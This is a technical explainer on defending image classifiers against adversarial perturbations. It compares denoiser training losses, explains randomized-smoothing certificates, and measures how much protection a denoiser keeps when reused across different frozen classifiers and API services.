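# Reusing one trained denoiser across many frozen classifiers and API-only models

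## The setting: frozen classifiers, denoisers and measures of robustness

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "lighthouse" to a picture. Classifiers that score well on ordinary photographs often fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered, even slightly. One defence puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier. The denoiser cleans the image and passes on a version of the same size. The classifier stays frozen, meaning that the defender doesn't change its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). Because the denoiser is a separate part, a defender can try to reuse it with another classifier. The defender can also put it in front of a commercial service that receives images and returns labels through an API, a programming interface over the internet, while the owner keeps the model hidden. How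 much protection remains after such a move has to be measured.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered one "gibbon" (described in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Each value in the picture moved by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can hold.

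The recipe is short. For every colour value in the image, the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error, that is, whether raising the value makes the error grow or shrink. The attacker then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and J the error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changes of size ε that all push the output in the same direction shift it by ε·m·n. The limit ε stays fixed, but the shift grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. They also note that the same altered image often fools several classifiers with different architectures.

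A threat model specifies what the attacker may do. For images, it usually limits the size of the perturbation, commonly measured by the L-infinity or L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every value in the image slightly. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places or spread it thinly across the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by the full 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

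There is no simple conversion between the two limits. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet-sized image by one level out of 255 gives an L2 length of about 1.5. A guarantee against L2 perturbations up to 0.5 therefore does not cover even this change, and comparing results under the two norms requires care.

### One denoiser for many classifiers

D is the denoiser and f is the frozen classifier. The pipeline passes an image x through D and then f, and outputs f(D(x)). The defender trains only D.

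The main alternative is to retrain the classifier, for example on adversarially altered images. Only someone who has the weights and can afford the training can do this, and *NADD* (2026), which proposes a denoising defence, points out that new attacks may force the owner to retrain the entire network again. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, use the example of medicine, where many pretrained models exist for different diseases, built on hundreds of brain-imaging datasets, and retraining them all is impractical. Their owners may also refuse to share the models, because an outsider who knows a model's details can sometimes reconstruct private training data.

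In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe two potential users of a defence that is separate from the classifier. A company that runs an image-labelling service may want to offer a robust version without maintaining and validating a second model. A customer of such a service may want robust answers but cannot retrain the model.

Training a new denoiser for each classifier would meet some of these needs, but it takes many hours of computation. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues spent about 9 hours on four V100 graphics processors training a basic denoiser, and another 36 to 42 hours tuning it to one classifier. A denoiser that still worked with the next classifier would avoid that tuning each time.

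Providers also change or retire the models that a denoiser protects. Microsoft will retire its Azure Image Analysis API on September 25, 2028, after which calls to it will fail. The company directs customers to other products. Anyone who had fitted a denoiser to the API would have to test whether it still helped with the replacement.

The target model is the classifier or API that the denoiser is meant to protect. A matched denoiser was trained with that classifier in the training loop, and a reused denoiser was trained without it. In a recent test of reuse, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tunes its denoiser with one classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, and then attacks it in front of two others, a larger WideResNet and a ResNet-50. (ResNets and WideResNets are families of image classifiers; the numbers give depth and width.) The denoiser beat the rival methods in that test on both new classifiers. This result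 doesn't show how much performance the denoiser lost through reuse, because measuring that loss requires a comparison with a denoiser tuned to each new classifier.

### What the defender can reach

How a defender can train the denoiser depends on what information they can get from the target model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) classifies the levels of access an attacker might have, and a defender who does not own the model faces the same limits.

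A defender who has the classifier's weights (white-box access) can compute exactly how a change in the denoiser's output alters the classifier's scores. The defender can then train the denoiser directly to produce images that the classifier labels correctly. This training produces a matched denoiser in the full sense.

With **output scores** only, the defender can send in any image and read a probability for every class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a Clarifai service that returned the probability that a picture was unsafe for work. The defender can calculate how badly the pipeline did on an image but cannot see which way to adjust the denoiser. To estimate this, the defender can use a zeroth-order gradient, which means changing the image slightly, querying again and inferring the slope from the difference. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 values,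 so testing each one separately takes over 3,000 queries for one image at one step of training. That would cost about seven dollars at the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai, which is $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance.

Many commercial services return a truncated list of labels with scores. Google Cloud's Vision API returns ten results by default, each label with a confidence between 0 and 1. *DetectLabels*, the labelling call of Amazon's Rekognition service, omits labels below 55% confidence unless the caller sets another threshold. In an example from its documentation, it labels a seaside picture lighthouse (98.5%), rock (79.2%) and sea (75.1%). These scores add up to far more than 100%, so they are separate confidences, not a probability distribution over classes. A defender can train on them while the label of interest stays on the list, but has to guess that label's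 score once it drops off.

A smaller difficulty is that labels in such lists can tie. In another AWS example, an image of a single tulip gets the labels "flower", "plant" and "tulip", all at 99.0562%. Salman and colleagues needed one answer per image, so when they met such ties they took whichever label came first.

The least informative level of access is the **top label only**. Nearly every small change to an image leaves the top label unchanged, so the difference between the results of two queries is usually zero and gives no direction for training. The defender can recover a graded signal by sending many randomly disturbed copies and counting how often the label changes, but this takes more queries. Ilyas and colleagues gave photo-tagging apps as their example of labels without scores. Some newer general-purpose models are close to this level. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs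 support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message stating that log-probabilities, the scores behind a model's output, are not available for reasoning models. Microsoft lists the GPT series among the replacements for its retiring image service, so a change of target model can also lower the level of access.

A defender can train the denoiser without the target model in two ways. One is to teach it to restore clean images, with no classifier involved. The other is to train it with a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and hope that the denoiser also works with the target model. Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a surrogate requires some knowledge of the target model and its task, which a defender of, say, a medical system may lack.

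Access to the classifier matters far less after training. The main method for proving robustness needs only the classifier's top labels, so a defender can apply it to any of these services.

### Randomized smoothing

That method is randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The steps are these:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make many copies of the image and add to every value in every copy an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
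2. Run each copy through the base classifier and write down the label.
3. Return the most frequent label, or abstain if no label has a clear lead.
4. From the counts, estimate pA, the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and pB, the same probability for the runner-up.
5. Compute the radius within which no perturbation can change the vote.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this radius, measured in the L2 norm, is

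R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker limited to a change of that length could alter one colour value by about 80 levels out of 255, or 1,000 values by two or three levels each, and the vote would stay the same.

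When an attacker perturbs the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the winning label may lose votes. To find the worst case, Cohen and colleagues considered all classifiers that give the label probability pA on the original cloud. They showed that the one that loses the most votes divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), where s is the length of the shift, and no classifier with the same pA can do worse. In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers the probability from 90% to 68%, and a shift of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where another label can win. They also proved that the formula for the certified radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from pA and pB alone.

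Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to pick the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on pA, and set pB to one minus that bound. They chose the bound so that the certificate for an image had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius that the method can certify.

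Raising σ enlarges the radius for given probabilities, but the noise also hides more of the image. The ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled 67% of unattacked images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

### Why the noise calls for a denoiser

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), this is why smoothing can be applied to any classifier without modification. However, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that in practice smoothing helps little unless the classifier has been trained on noisy or adversarial images, which rules out most pretrained classifiers.

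The reason is the amount of noise. For an ImageNet-sized picture, σ = 0.25 produces a noise pattern with an L2 length of about 97, some 300 times the radius in the worked example. Cohen and colleagues observe that at such levels the distributions of natural and noisy images hardly overlap. A classifier trained on clean photographs has seen no noisy ones, so its labels vary from one noisy copy to the next, which lowers pA and shrinks the radius. When Salman and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 without a denoiser, it labelled about 10% of unattacked images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes.

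Cohen and colleagues solved the problem by training the classifier itself on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, the method of Salman and colleagues, instead keeps the classifier frozen and puts a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser D turns each noisy copy x + δ into something close to a clean photograph, the frozen classifier f labels the result, and the vote runs over the labels f(D(x + δ)). On ImageNet, for perturbations of L2 length up to 0.5, a matched denoiser raised the share of images that a ResNet-50 provably classified correctly from 4% to 33%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison.

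In this scheme, the denoiser has to remove only the random noise that the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows. Removing the attacker's perturbation is harder. Salman and colleagues note that several earlier defences tried this by transforming the image, but stronger attacks broke them. Adversarial purification, a later line of work that includes *NADD* and *AMRM-Pure*, also aims to remove the perturbation, generally with generative models. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are now used in denoised smoothing too, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes them as highly effective denoisers even off the shelf.

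The theorem treats any pair of denoiser and classifier as a single base classifier, so the certificates remain valid even when the two are poorly matched. A poor match lowers pA, which leads to smaller radii, more abstentions and more wrong labels. A defender who swaps one component can therefore measure any loss in performance by certifying the new pair.

### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of gain kept

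Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed pipeline labels correctly with a proven radius of at least r. Robust accuracy is the share that a pipeline still labels correctly under a particular attack, such as the 44.23% that *NADD* reports on ImageNet. For the same pipeline and the same limit on perturbations, accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified figure, apart from sampling error, and at most the robust figure, because an attack stronger than the one tested may exist. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. So if one paper reports a high robust accuracy and another reports a modest certified accuracy, the comparison does not show that the first paper's defence is safer.

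*LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues deterministic guarantees, argues that smoothing's false-certificate rate, even below 0.1%, is too high where security demands an absolute guarantee. It also objects to the thousands or tens of thousands of classifier runs that smoothing needs per image. The number of runs is a real drawback, especially for someone who pays per query. The error rate seems the weaker objection here, since the defender chooses it in advance, while a defence tested only by attack comes with no error rate.

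To measure reuse, one compares three accuracies on the same test images and under the same threat model: with no denoiser, with a matched denoiser and with a reused one. The share of gain kept is

(reused − undefended) / (matched − undefended)

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at some radius when smoothed without a denoiser, 60% with a matched denoiser and 50% with a reused one. The matched denoiser gains 50 points and the reused one gains 40, so the share is 40/50, or 0.8. The share is zero if the reused denoiser has no effect, negative if it lowers accuracy, and above one if it beats the matched denoiser. For robust accuracy, "undefended" means the classifier alone under the same attack. The share is unreliable when the matched denoiser adds little. With 10% undefended, 12% matched and 11% reused, the share is 0.5, but it would be 1 if the classifier got one more image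 in a hundred right with the reused denoiser.

The share also leaves out clean accuracy, the proportion of unattacked images that the pipeline labels correctly. Clean accuracy matters because most images that reach a classifier are unattacked. If the matched denoiser in the invented example had a clean accuracy of 85% and the reused one 65%, the share would still be 0.8, but users of the reused one would get 20 more wrong labels per 100 unattacked images.

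A reused denoiser can also give higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than a matched one. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, Salman and colleagues report certified accuracies of 7% without a denoiser, 56% with a matched one and 45% with one trained on other classifiers. The reused denoiser therefore kept 38 of the 49 percentage points gained, or 78%. Accuracy on unaltered images was 72% with the matched denoiser and 81% with the reused one. Reuse may not fully explain this difference, because Salman and colleagues picked the best model separately for each entry, over several noise levels, and a lower σ would by itself tend to raise clean accuracy.

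## Choosing the loss that trains the denoiser

A network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The simplest loss for a denoiser compares the cleaned picture with the original, pixel by pixel, and involves no classifier. Other losses compare a frozen classifier's outputs on the two pictures. Training with these usually protects that classifier better, but it also fits the denoiser to that classifier, so the denoiser may work less well with others.

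### Pixel, feature, logit and stability losses

In denoised smoothing, where the denoiser D has to remove random noise δ from an image x, the usual pixel loss is the mean squared error:

L_pixel = E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²

E stands for the average over training images and noise. The defender needs only unlabelled images, and the formula does not depend on a classifier.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained denoisers to remove an attacker's perturbation instead of random noise. Their pixel loss is the sum of absolute differences between the clean image x and the denoised image x̂. A classifier still has some influence here, because Liao and colleagues made the training images by attacking three ImageNet classifiers. They then proposed to measure the difference inside the frozen classifier f:

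L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the classifier's output at layer l. In the feature loss, l is the last convolutional layer, which still records roughly where each pattern is in the image. In the logit loss, l is the logit layer, which gives the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. Neither loss needs labelled images. Liao and colleagues also tested a class-label loss, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier predicts the wrong label.

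The feature loss ties the denoiser most closely to one classifier, because another network's last convolutional layer may have a different size and its values may not represent the same patterns. Logits are easier to carry over, since classifiers with the same classes all output one score per class. But the logit loss still trains the denoiser to reproduce all of one classifier's scores, including those for classes that have no chance of being predicted.

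The stability loss of Salman and colleagues uses only the winning label:

L_stab = E ℓ_CE(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))

F gives the classifier's probabilities for the denoised image, and f(x) is the label the classifier gave the clean image. The cross-entropy loss ℓ_CE is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F assigns to f(x). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

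Because the classifier supplies the labels, the defender doesn't need annotated images. But the denoiser also learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes. This seems to matter little in practice. When Salman and colleagues used the correct labels instead, certified accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and four commercial services.

Training the denoiser with a loss that uses a classifier requires that classifier's weights to compute exact gradients. API customers don't have the weights, so they need a surrogate classifier or zeroth-order gradient estimates.

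### Error amplification

The table shows why Liao and colleagues abandoned a loss based on pixels. They tested their denoisers in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 10,000 photographs that they had attacked in several ways. The denoiser was a U-Net, an image-to-image network with shortcuts that carry fine detail from its early layers to its late ones. The table gives the percentage of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, and ε is the largest change to any colour value, in levels out of 255.

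| Loss used to train the denoiser | Clean images | Attacks using Inception v3, ε = 4 | Attacks using Inception v3, ε = 16 | Attacks made on another model, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixel | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Feature | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Logit | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Class label | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

Pixel error was a poor guide to whether the classifier would recover. At ε = 16, the pixel-trained U-Net cut the average distance from the clean image by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was only 13.8%, slightly lower than with no denoiser. A simpler denoiser without the U-Net's shortcuts left more than twice that distance, 0.0360, yet accuracy reached 36.7%. With the logit-guided U-Net, accuracy was 69.2%.

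To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier. At each layer they computed

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

which is the size of the disturbance relative to the layer's normal values, with x_p as the perturbed image. They averaged the results over 30 attacked pictures. After pixel denoising, the disturbance was small at the input but grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was close to that of an attacked image with no denoising. Random noise caused a much smaller disturbance at the top. Liao and colleagues call this growth error amplification. With the logit-guided denoiser, the disturbance at the top was close to that of random noise.

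The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, that small changes add up when they all push the same way, suggests an explanation. Liao and colleagues compared the perturbation the attacker added with the one the pixel-trained denoiser subtracted, and found that the denoiser removed only part of the attack. The remainder is a weaker copy of the attack and still pushes in the harmful direction. The logit-guided denoiser tended to subtract more than the attacker had added, and it scattered further changes over the picture. Its images were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked ones were, but the classifier could classify them correctly.

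In these attacks, the attacker computed each perturbation against classifiers alone, without the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call the attacks white-box but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name. The comparison between losses is still informative, since every denoiser was tested on the same images. However, the 69.2% does not measure robustness against an attacker who knows about the denoiser, and such attackers later defeated this denoiser.

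### Three training recipes and their cost

Salman and colleagues compared three ways to train the denoiser: with the pixel loss alone, with the stability loss from scratch, and with the pixel loss followed by fine-tuning with the stability loss. The training times below are from 2020. The CIFAR-10 ranges cover three denoiser designs, and the ImageNet ranges cover fine-tuning with three sizes of ResNet.

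| Images and hardware | Pixel loss alone | Stability loss from scratch | Fine-tuning after pixel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one P100 processor | 0.8 to 3 hours | 10 to 26 hours | 0.3 to 0.75 hours more |
| ImageNet, four V100 processors | about 9 hours | not attempted | 36 to 42 hours more |

Fine-tuning takes little time on CIFAR-10 but accounts for most of the training time on ImageNet, where it ran for 20 passes through the training images, compared with five for the pixel loss. Each ImageNet pass took about two hours. Stability training from scratch ran for 600 passes on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet because even 100 passes would have taken more than a week.

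They also trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ. Producing fine-tuned ImageNet denoisers at three noise levels for one classifier would take roughly 135 to 155 hours on the same four processors.

The extra training generally helped. On CIFAR-10, with the target's weights available and σ = 0.25, stability training from scratch gave higher certified accuracy than either of the other recipes. At radius 0.25, the matched denoiser reached 56%, only three points below a classifier trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, fine-tuned denoisers beat pixel-trained ones for all three ResNets at every noise level tested. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* still credits the stability loss with the better results.

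The one exception was on CIFAR-10 with a hidden target and σ = 0.5, where the pixel-trained denoiser did better at small radii than the one trained from scratch on surrogates with the stability loss. Salman and colleagues reply that anyone interested in small radii would choose a lower σ anyway. That is reasonable advice for picking a noise level, but the result also shows that training with classifiers other than the target can produce a worse denoiser than training without any classifier.

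The guided denoisers produced worse-looking pictures. On an elephant image at σ = 1.0, the pixel-trained denoiser gave a cleaner result, while the fine-tuned one left strange artefacts but certified better. This fits what Liao and colleagues saw with the logit loss. A loss computed from the classifier's output does not penalise marks that the classifier ignores, so the denoiser can leave them in the image. These marks might affect a second classifier, and anyone inspecting the denoised images will notice them.

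### What newer purifiers change

In *ADBM* (2024), a diffusion-based purifier, the frozen classifier helps choose the training examples but is not part of the loss that updates the denoiser. Each training step first searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier as wrong as possible about the denoised image. It then uses a reconstruction loss to update the denoiser to restore the clean image despite that perturbation. ADBM fine-tunes an existing diffusion model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

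On CIFAR-10, this denoiser averaged 53.5% accuracy under three kinds of attack that took the whole pipeline into account. The average was 50.1% when the perturbations came from the diffusion model's own loss, without the classifier. Including the classifier gave almost no benefit, with an average of 50.2%, if the random noise or the diffusion time step varied during the search for a perturbation, presumably because this kept changing the search's objective.

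*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) has a cleaner test of the same idea. It fine-tunes the denoiser with the same pixel reconstruction loss each time and changes only the training examples. Without fine-tuning, one CIFAR-10 pipeline had a robust accuracy of 47.3% under an L-infinity attack. Fine-tuning on clean images left it at 47.3%, and fine-tuning on perturbations chosen to increase the pixel error gave 47.0%. Perturbations chosen to fool the classifier raised it to 51.5%, so the benefit came from using the classifier to choose the perturbations, not from extra training alone. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0%, and from 35.3% to 35.8% under a stronger attack.

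*AMRM-Pure* is closer to the older sequence of pixel loss followed by guided fine-tuning. Its denoiser first learns to reconstruct hidden image patches. The defender then generates attacks on the denoiser and classifier together and fine-tunes the denoiser to lower the classifier's error on them. In the diffusion-based version, this second stage raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.6% to 62.1% and clean accuracy by about a point. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 32.3% to 36.9%.

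The CIFAR-10 gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on the number of diffusion time steps. Fine-tuning added nothing at 15 steps, about one point at 20, 11.6 points at 25, and 6.5 at 30. The 11.6-point gain is therefore not a reliable estimate of what this kind of fine-tuning adds in general.

The main evidence in favour of a pixel loss comes from *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025). Its denoiser learns to restore attacked and partly masked images, and the loss is the absolute pixel difference, with no classifier term. On ImageNet at ε = 4, a ResNet-50 behind this denoiser labelled 73.9% of attacked images correctly. At the same ε, an Inception v3 behind the pixel-trained U-Net of Liao and colleagues labelled only 20.0% correctly. The classifiers and attacks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a pixel loss need not lead to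 the collapse that Liao and colleagues saw.

Like Liao and colleagues, however, Chen and Lu used attacks that ignored the denoiser. Such attacks can make a defence look much more robust than it is. In Chen and Lu's tests, DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, kept about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* reports about 46% for DiffPure at the same ε under an attack on the full pipeline. Until someone attacks Chen and Lu's denoiser in that way, its results are weak grounds for dropping the classifier from training.

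### Which recipe to choose

If the defender knows the target and has its weights, the best-supported choice is to train with the pixel loss and then fine-tune through the target with the stability loss. On small images such as CIFAR-10's, stability training from scratch is feasible and gave higher certified accuracy. Results from newer purifiers also support using the classifier, but they are for accuracy under attack, so the results of Salman and colleagues are a more direct guide for a defender who wants certificates.

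A defender may know the target's classes but be unable to obtain its weights. In that case, it is safer to train the denoiser with the pixel loss first, then fine-tune it with the stability loss on a surrogate that has the same classes. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that one surrogate was enough for a fine-tuned denoiser, while stability training from scratch needed more. Starting with the pixel loss probably helps because the denoiser learns to produce something close to a natural photograph before any one classifier influences it.

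The pixel loss is the sensible default when the defender knows nothing about the future target, because there is no basis for choosing a surrogate. Once the target is known, the defender can fine-tune the same denoiser, which saves the first nine hours of training on ImageNet. The defender should also keep the original, test both versions on the target and use the one that certifies better.

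## Moving a trained denoiser to another classifier

Liao and colleagues, Salman and colleagues and *ADBM* each compared a reused denoiser with one trained for the target classifier. The reused denoiser kept between 45% and 100% of the other's gain. The share was lowest for certification on CIFAR-10, and there are signs that it falls when the new classifier's architecture is very different from the original's.

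### From Inception v3 to a ResNet

Liao and colleagues trained one denoiser using Inception v3's logits and another using a ResNet's, then put each in front of the ResNet. The table gives the percentage of images that the ResNet labeled correctly, for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and for attacked versions of them.

| Images | No denoiser | Reused (Inception v3) | Matched (ResNet) | Share of gain kept |
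|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.5 | 77.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Attacks made on Inception v3, ε = 4 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 98% |
| Attacks made on Inception v3, ε = 16 | 38.4 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 97% |
| Attacks made on Inception v4, ε = 4 | 67.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 95% |
| Attacks made on Inception v4, ε = 16 | 48.6 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 93% |

The reused denoiser lost very little accuracy, but the test was easier than a real change of target. Liao and colleagues computed the attacks on Inception networks, without taking either the denoiser or the ResNet into account. Without any defence, the ResNet still classified 38.4% of the images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 14.4% for Inception v3, which was attacked directly. Attacks computed on the ResNet itself would have given both denoisers more errors to correct.

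The reused denoiser's training images included attacks on a ResNet-50, alone and in combination with two other networks. The 97% therefore reflects a change in the guiding classifier but not in the training attacks. A defender who knows nothing about the next target could not count on having attacks on a similar network in the training set.

Liao and colleagues won a defence competition at the NIPS conference in 2017 with an entry that averaged the logits of four classifiers. They trained a separate denoiser for each classifier instead of reusing one.

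### Certified accuracy after a move

The tests by Salman and colleagues avoid both weaknesses because they involve no attacks in training or testing. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. "Trained on noise" means a classifier trained on noisy images by the method of Cohen and colleagues, with no denoiser in front of it.

| Target | L2 radius | No denoiser | Reused | Matched | Trained on noise | Share of gain kept |
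|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 32 | 48 | 50 | 62 | 89% |
| | 0.5 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 52 | 93% |
| | 0.75 | 2 | 19 | 20 | 45 | 94% |
| | 1.0 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 39 | 86% |
| | 1.25 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 34 | 64% |
| | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 29 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 7 | 45 | 56 | 59 | 78% |
| | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 41 | 45 | 45% |
| | 0.75 | 0 | 15 | 28 | 31 | 54% |
| | 1.0 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 21 | 68% |
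| | 1.25 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 69% |
| | 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 77% |

Two smaller ImageNet classifiers gave similar results. At radius 0.5, a ResNet-34 went from 2% to 32% with either the reused or the matched denoiser. A ResNet-18 went from 1% to 26% with the reused denoiser and to 29% with the matched one, so the reused denoiser achieved 89% of the matched one's gain.

The shares at large radii deserve little weight. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, the two denoisers certified 4% and 6% of images, so rounding could change the share a lot. On CIFAR-10, the rise in the share from 45% to 77% as the radius grows is misleading. The reused denoiser's certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 10%, which is what giving every image the same label would achieve, since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 16%, against 44% for the matched denoiser.

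### Why reuse cost more on CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues did not investigate the difference between the two datasets, so the explanations that follow are inferences from their set-up and results.

Part of the difference arises because the share compares a reused denoiser with a matched one, and the matched one was not very good on ImageNet. It certified 33% of images at radius 0.5, while the classifier trained on noise certified 52%. On CIFAR-10 the matched denoiser came much closer to the noise-trained classifier, with 41% against 45%, which set a higher standard for the reused one. Compared with the noise-trained classifier instead, the reused denoiser achieved 27 of a possible 48 points on ImageNet (56%) and 17 of 42 on CIFAR-10 (40%). This comparison reduces the gap between the datasets from 48 percentage points to 16.

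The training recipes also differed. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a pixel-trained denoiser at a tenth of the original learning rate, so it probably stayed close to a general-purpose denoiser. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the best denoisers were trained with the stability loss alone. That loss doesn't keep the output close to a natural photograph, which leaves the denoiser freer to adapt to the classifiers it trains with. This recipe also produced the best reused denoiser at this noise level. It may have raised matched accuracy more than reused accuracy, which would lower the share even though both improved.

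The noise level probably explains much of the rest. Salman and colleagues certified each image with 10,000 noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the procedure can only conclude that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. That is 0.38 for σ = 0.12 and 0.80 for σ = 0.25, so certifying larger radii requires more noise. The published figures are the best over several noise levels, and the clean accuracies suggest where the choice changed:

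- With matched denoisers on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 72% in the entry for radius 0.25 and 62% in those for 0.5 and 0.75.
- With reused denoisers it was 81%, then 68%, then only 21%.

Most likely, the reused denoiser almost stopped working at σ = 0.5 while the matched one still worked, so at radius 0.5 the matched pipeline could use the higher noise level but the reused one was limited to σ = 0.25. Heavier noise hides more of the picture, so the denoiser has to fill in more, and what it fills in may suit only the classifiers used to train it. This collapse did not happen on ImageNet, where clean accuracy with the reused denoiser stayed within eight points of the matched figure at every radius, perhaps because the denoiser had already learned from the pixel loss to fill gaps with plausible photographic detail.

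Similar architectures may have helped on ImageNet too. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the denoisers for the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34, which are smaller members of the same family. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, they used 14 other networks, including VGG and MobileNet, but several of these were also ResNets or close relatives. A clearer test would move a ResNet-trained denoiser to a different kind of ImageNet classifier. The only ImageNet targets of unknown design they tried were commercial services, and no one outside the companies could train a matched denoiser for those with exact gradients.

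The figures for reused denoisers are the best over several denoisers and noise levels, so a defender who wants similar results would need to try several on the target and keep the best. This requires only top labels, but at 10,000 queries per image it is expensive on a paid service.

### Purifiers under attacks on the whole pipeline

*ADBM* has the most informative comparison for an attacker who knows about the denoiser. Its denoiser is a diffusion model fine-tuned on attacks against a WideResNet-70-16. The researchers moved it to a smaller WideResNet-28-10 and to a vision transformer (ViT), which learns how patches of an image relate to one another, whereas a ResNet slides small filters over the image. They also fine-tuned a matched denoiser for each of these two classifiers. The attack took 200 gradient steps through the denoiser and classifier together, averaging 20 random runs at each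 step because a diffusion model's outputs vary slightly between runs.

The table gives percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure uses a diffusion model without this fine-tuning, so no classifier influenced it. The last column counts only the improvement over DiffPure.

| Target and attack | DiffPure | Reused | Matched | Share of fine-tuning gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, average of three norms | 48.8 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 95% |
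| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity only | 42.4 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 93% |
| ViT, average of three norms | 39.5 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 66% |
| ViT, L-infinity only | 25.0 | 28.9 | 30.9 | 66% |

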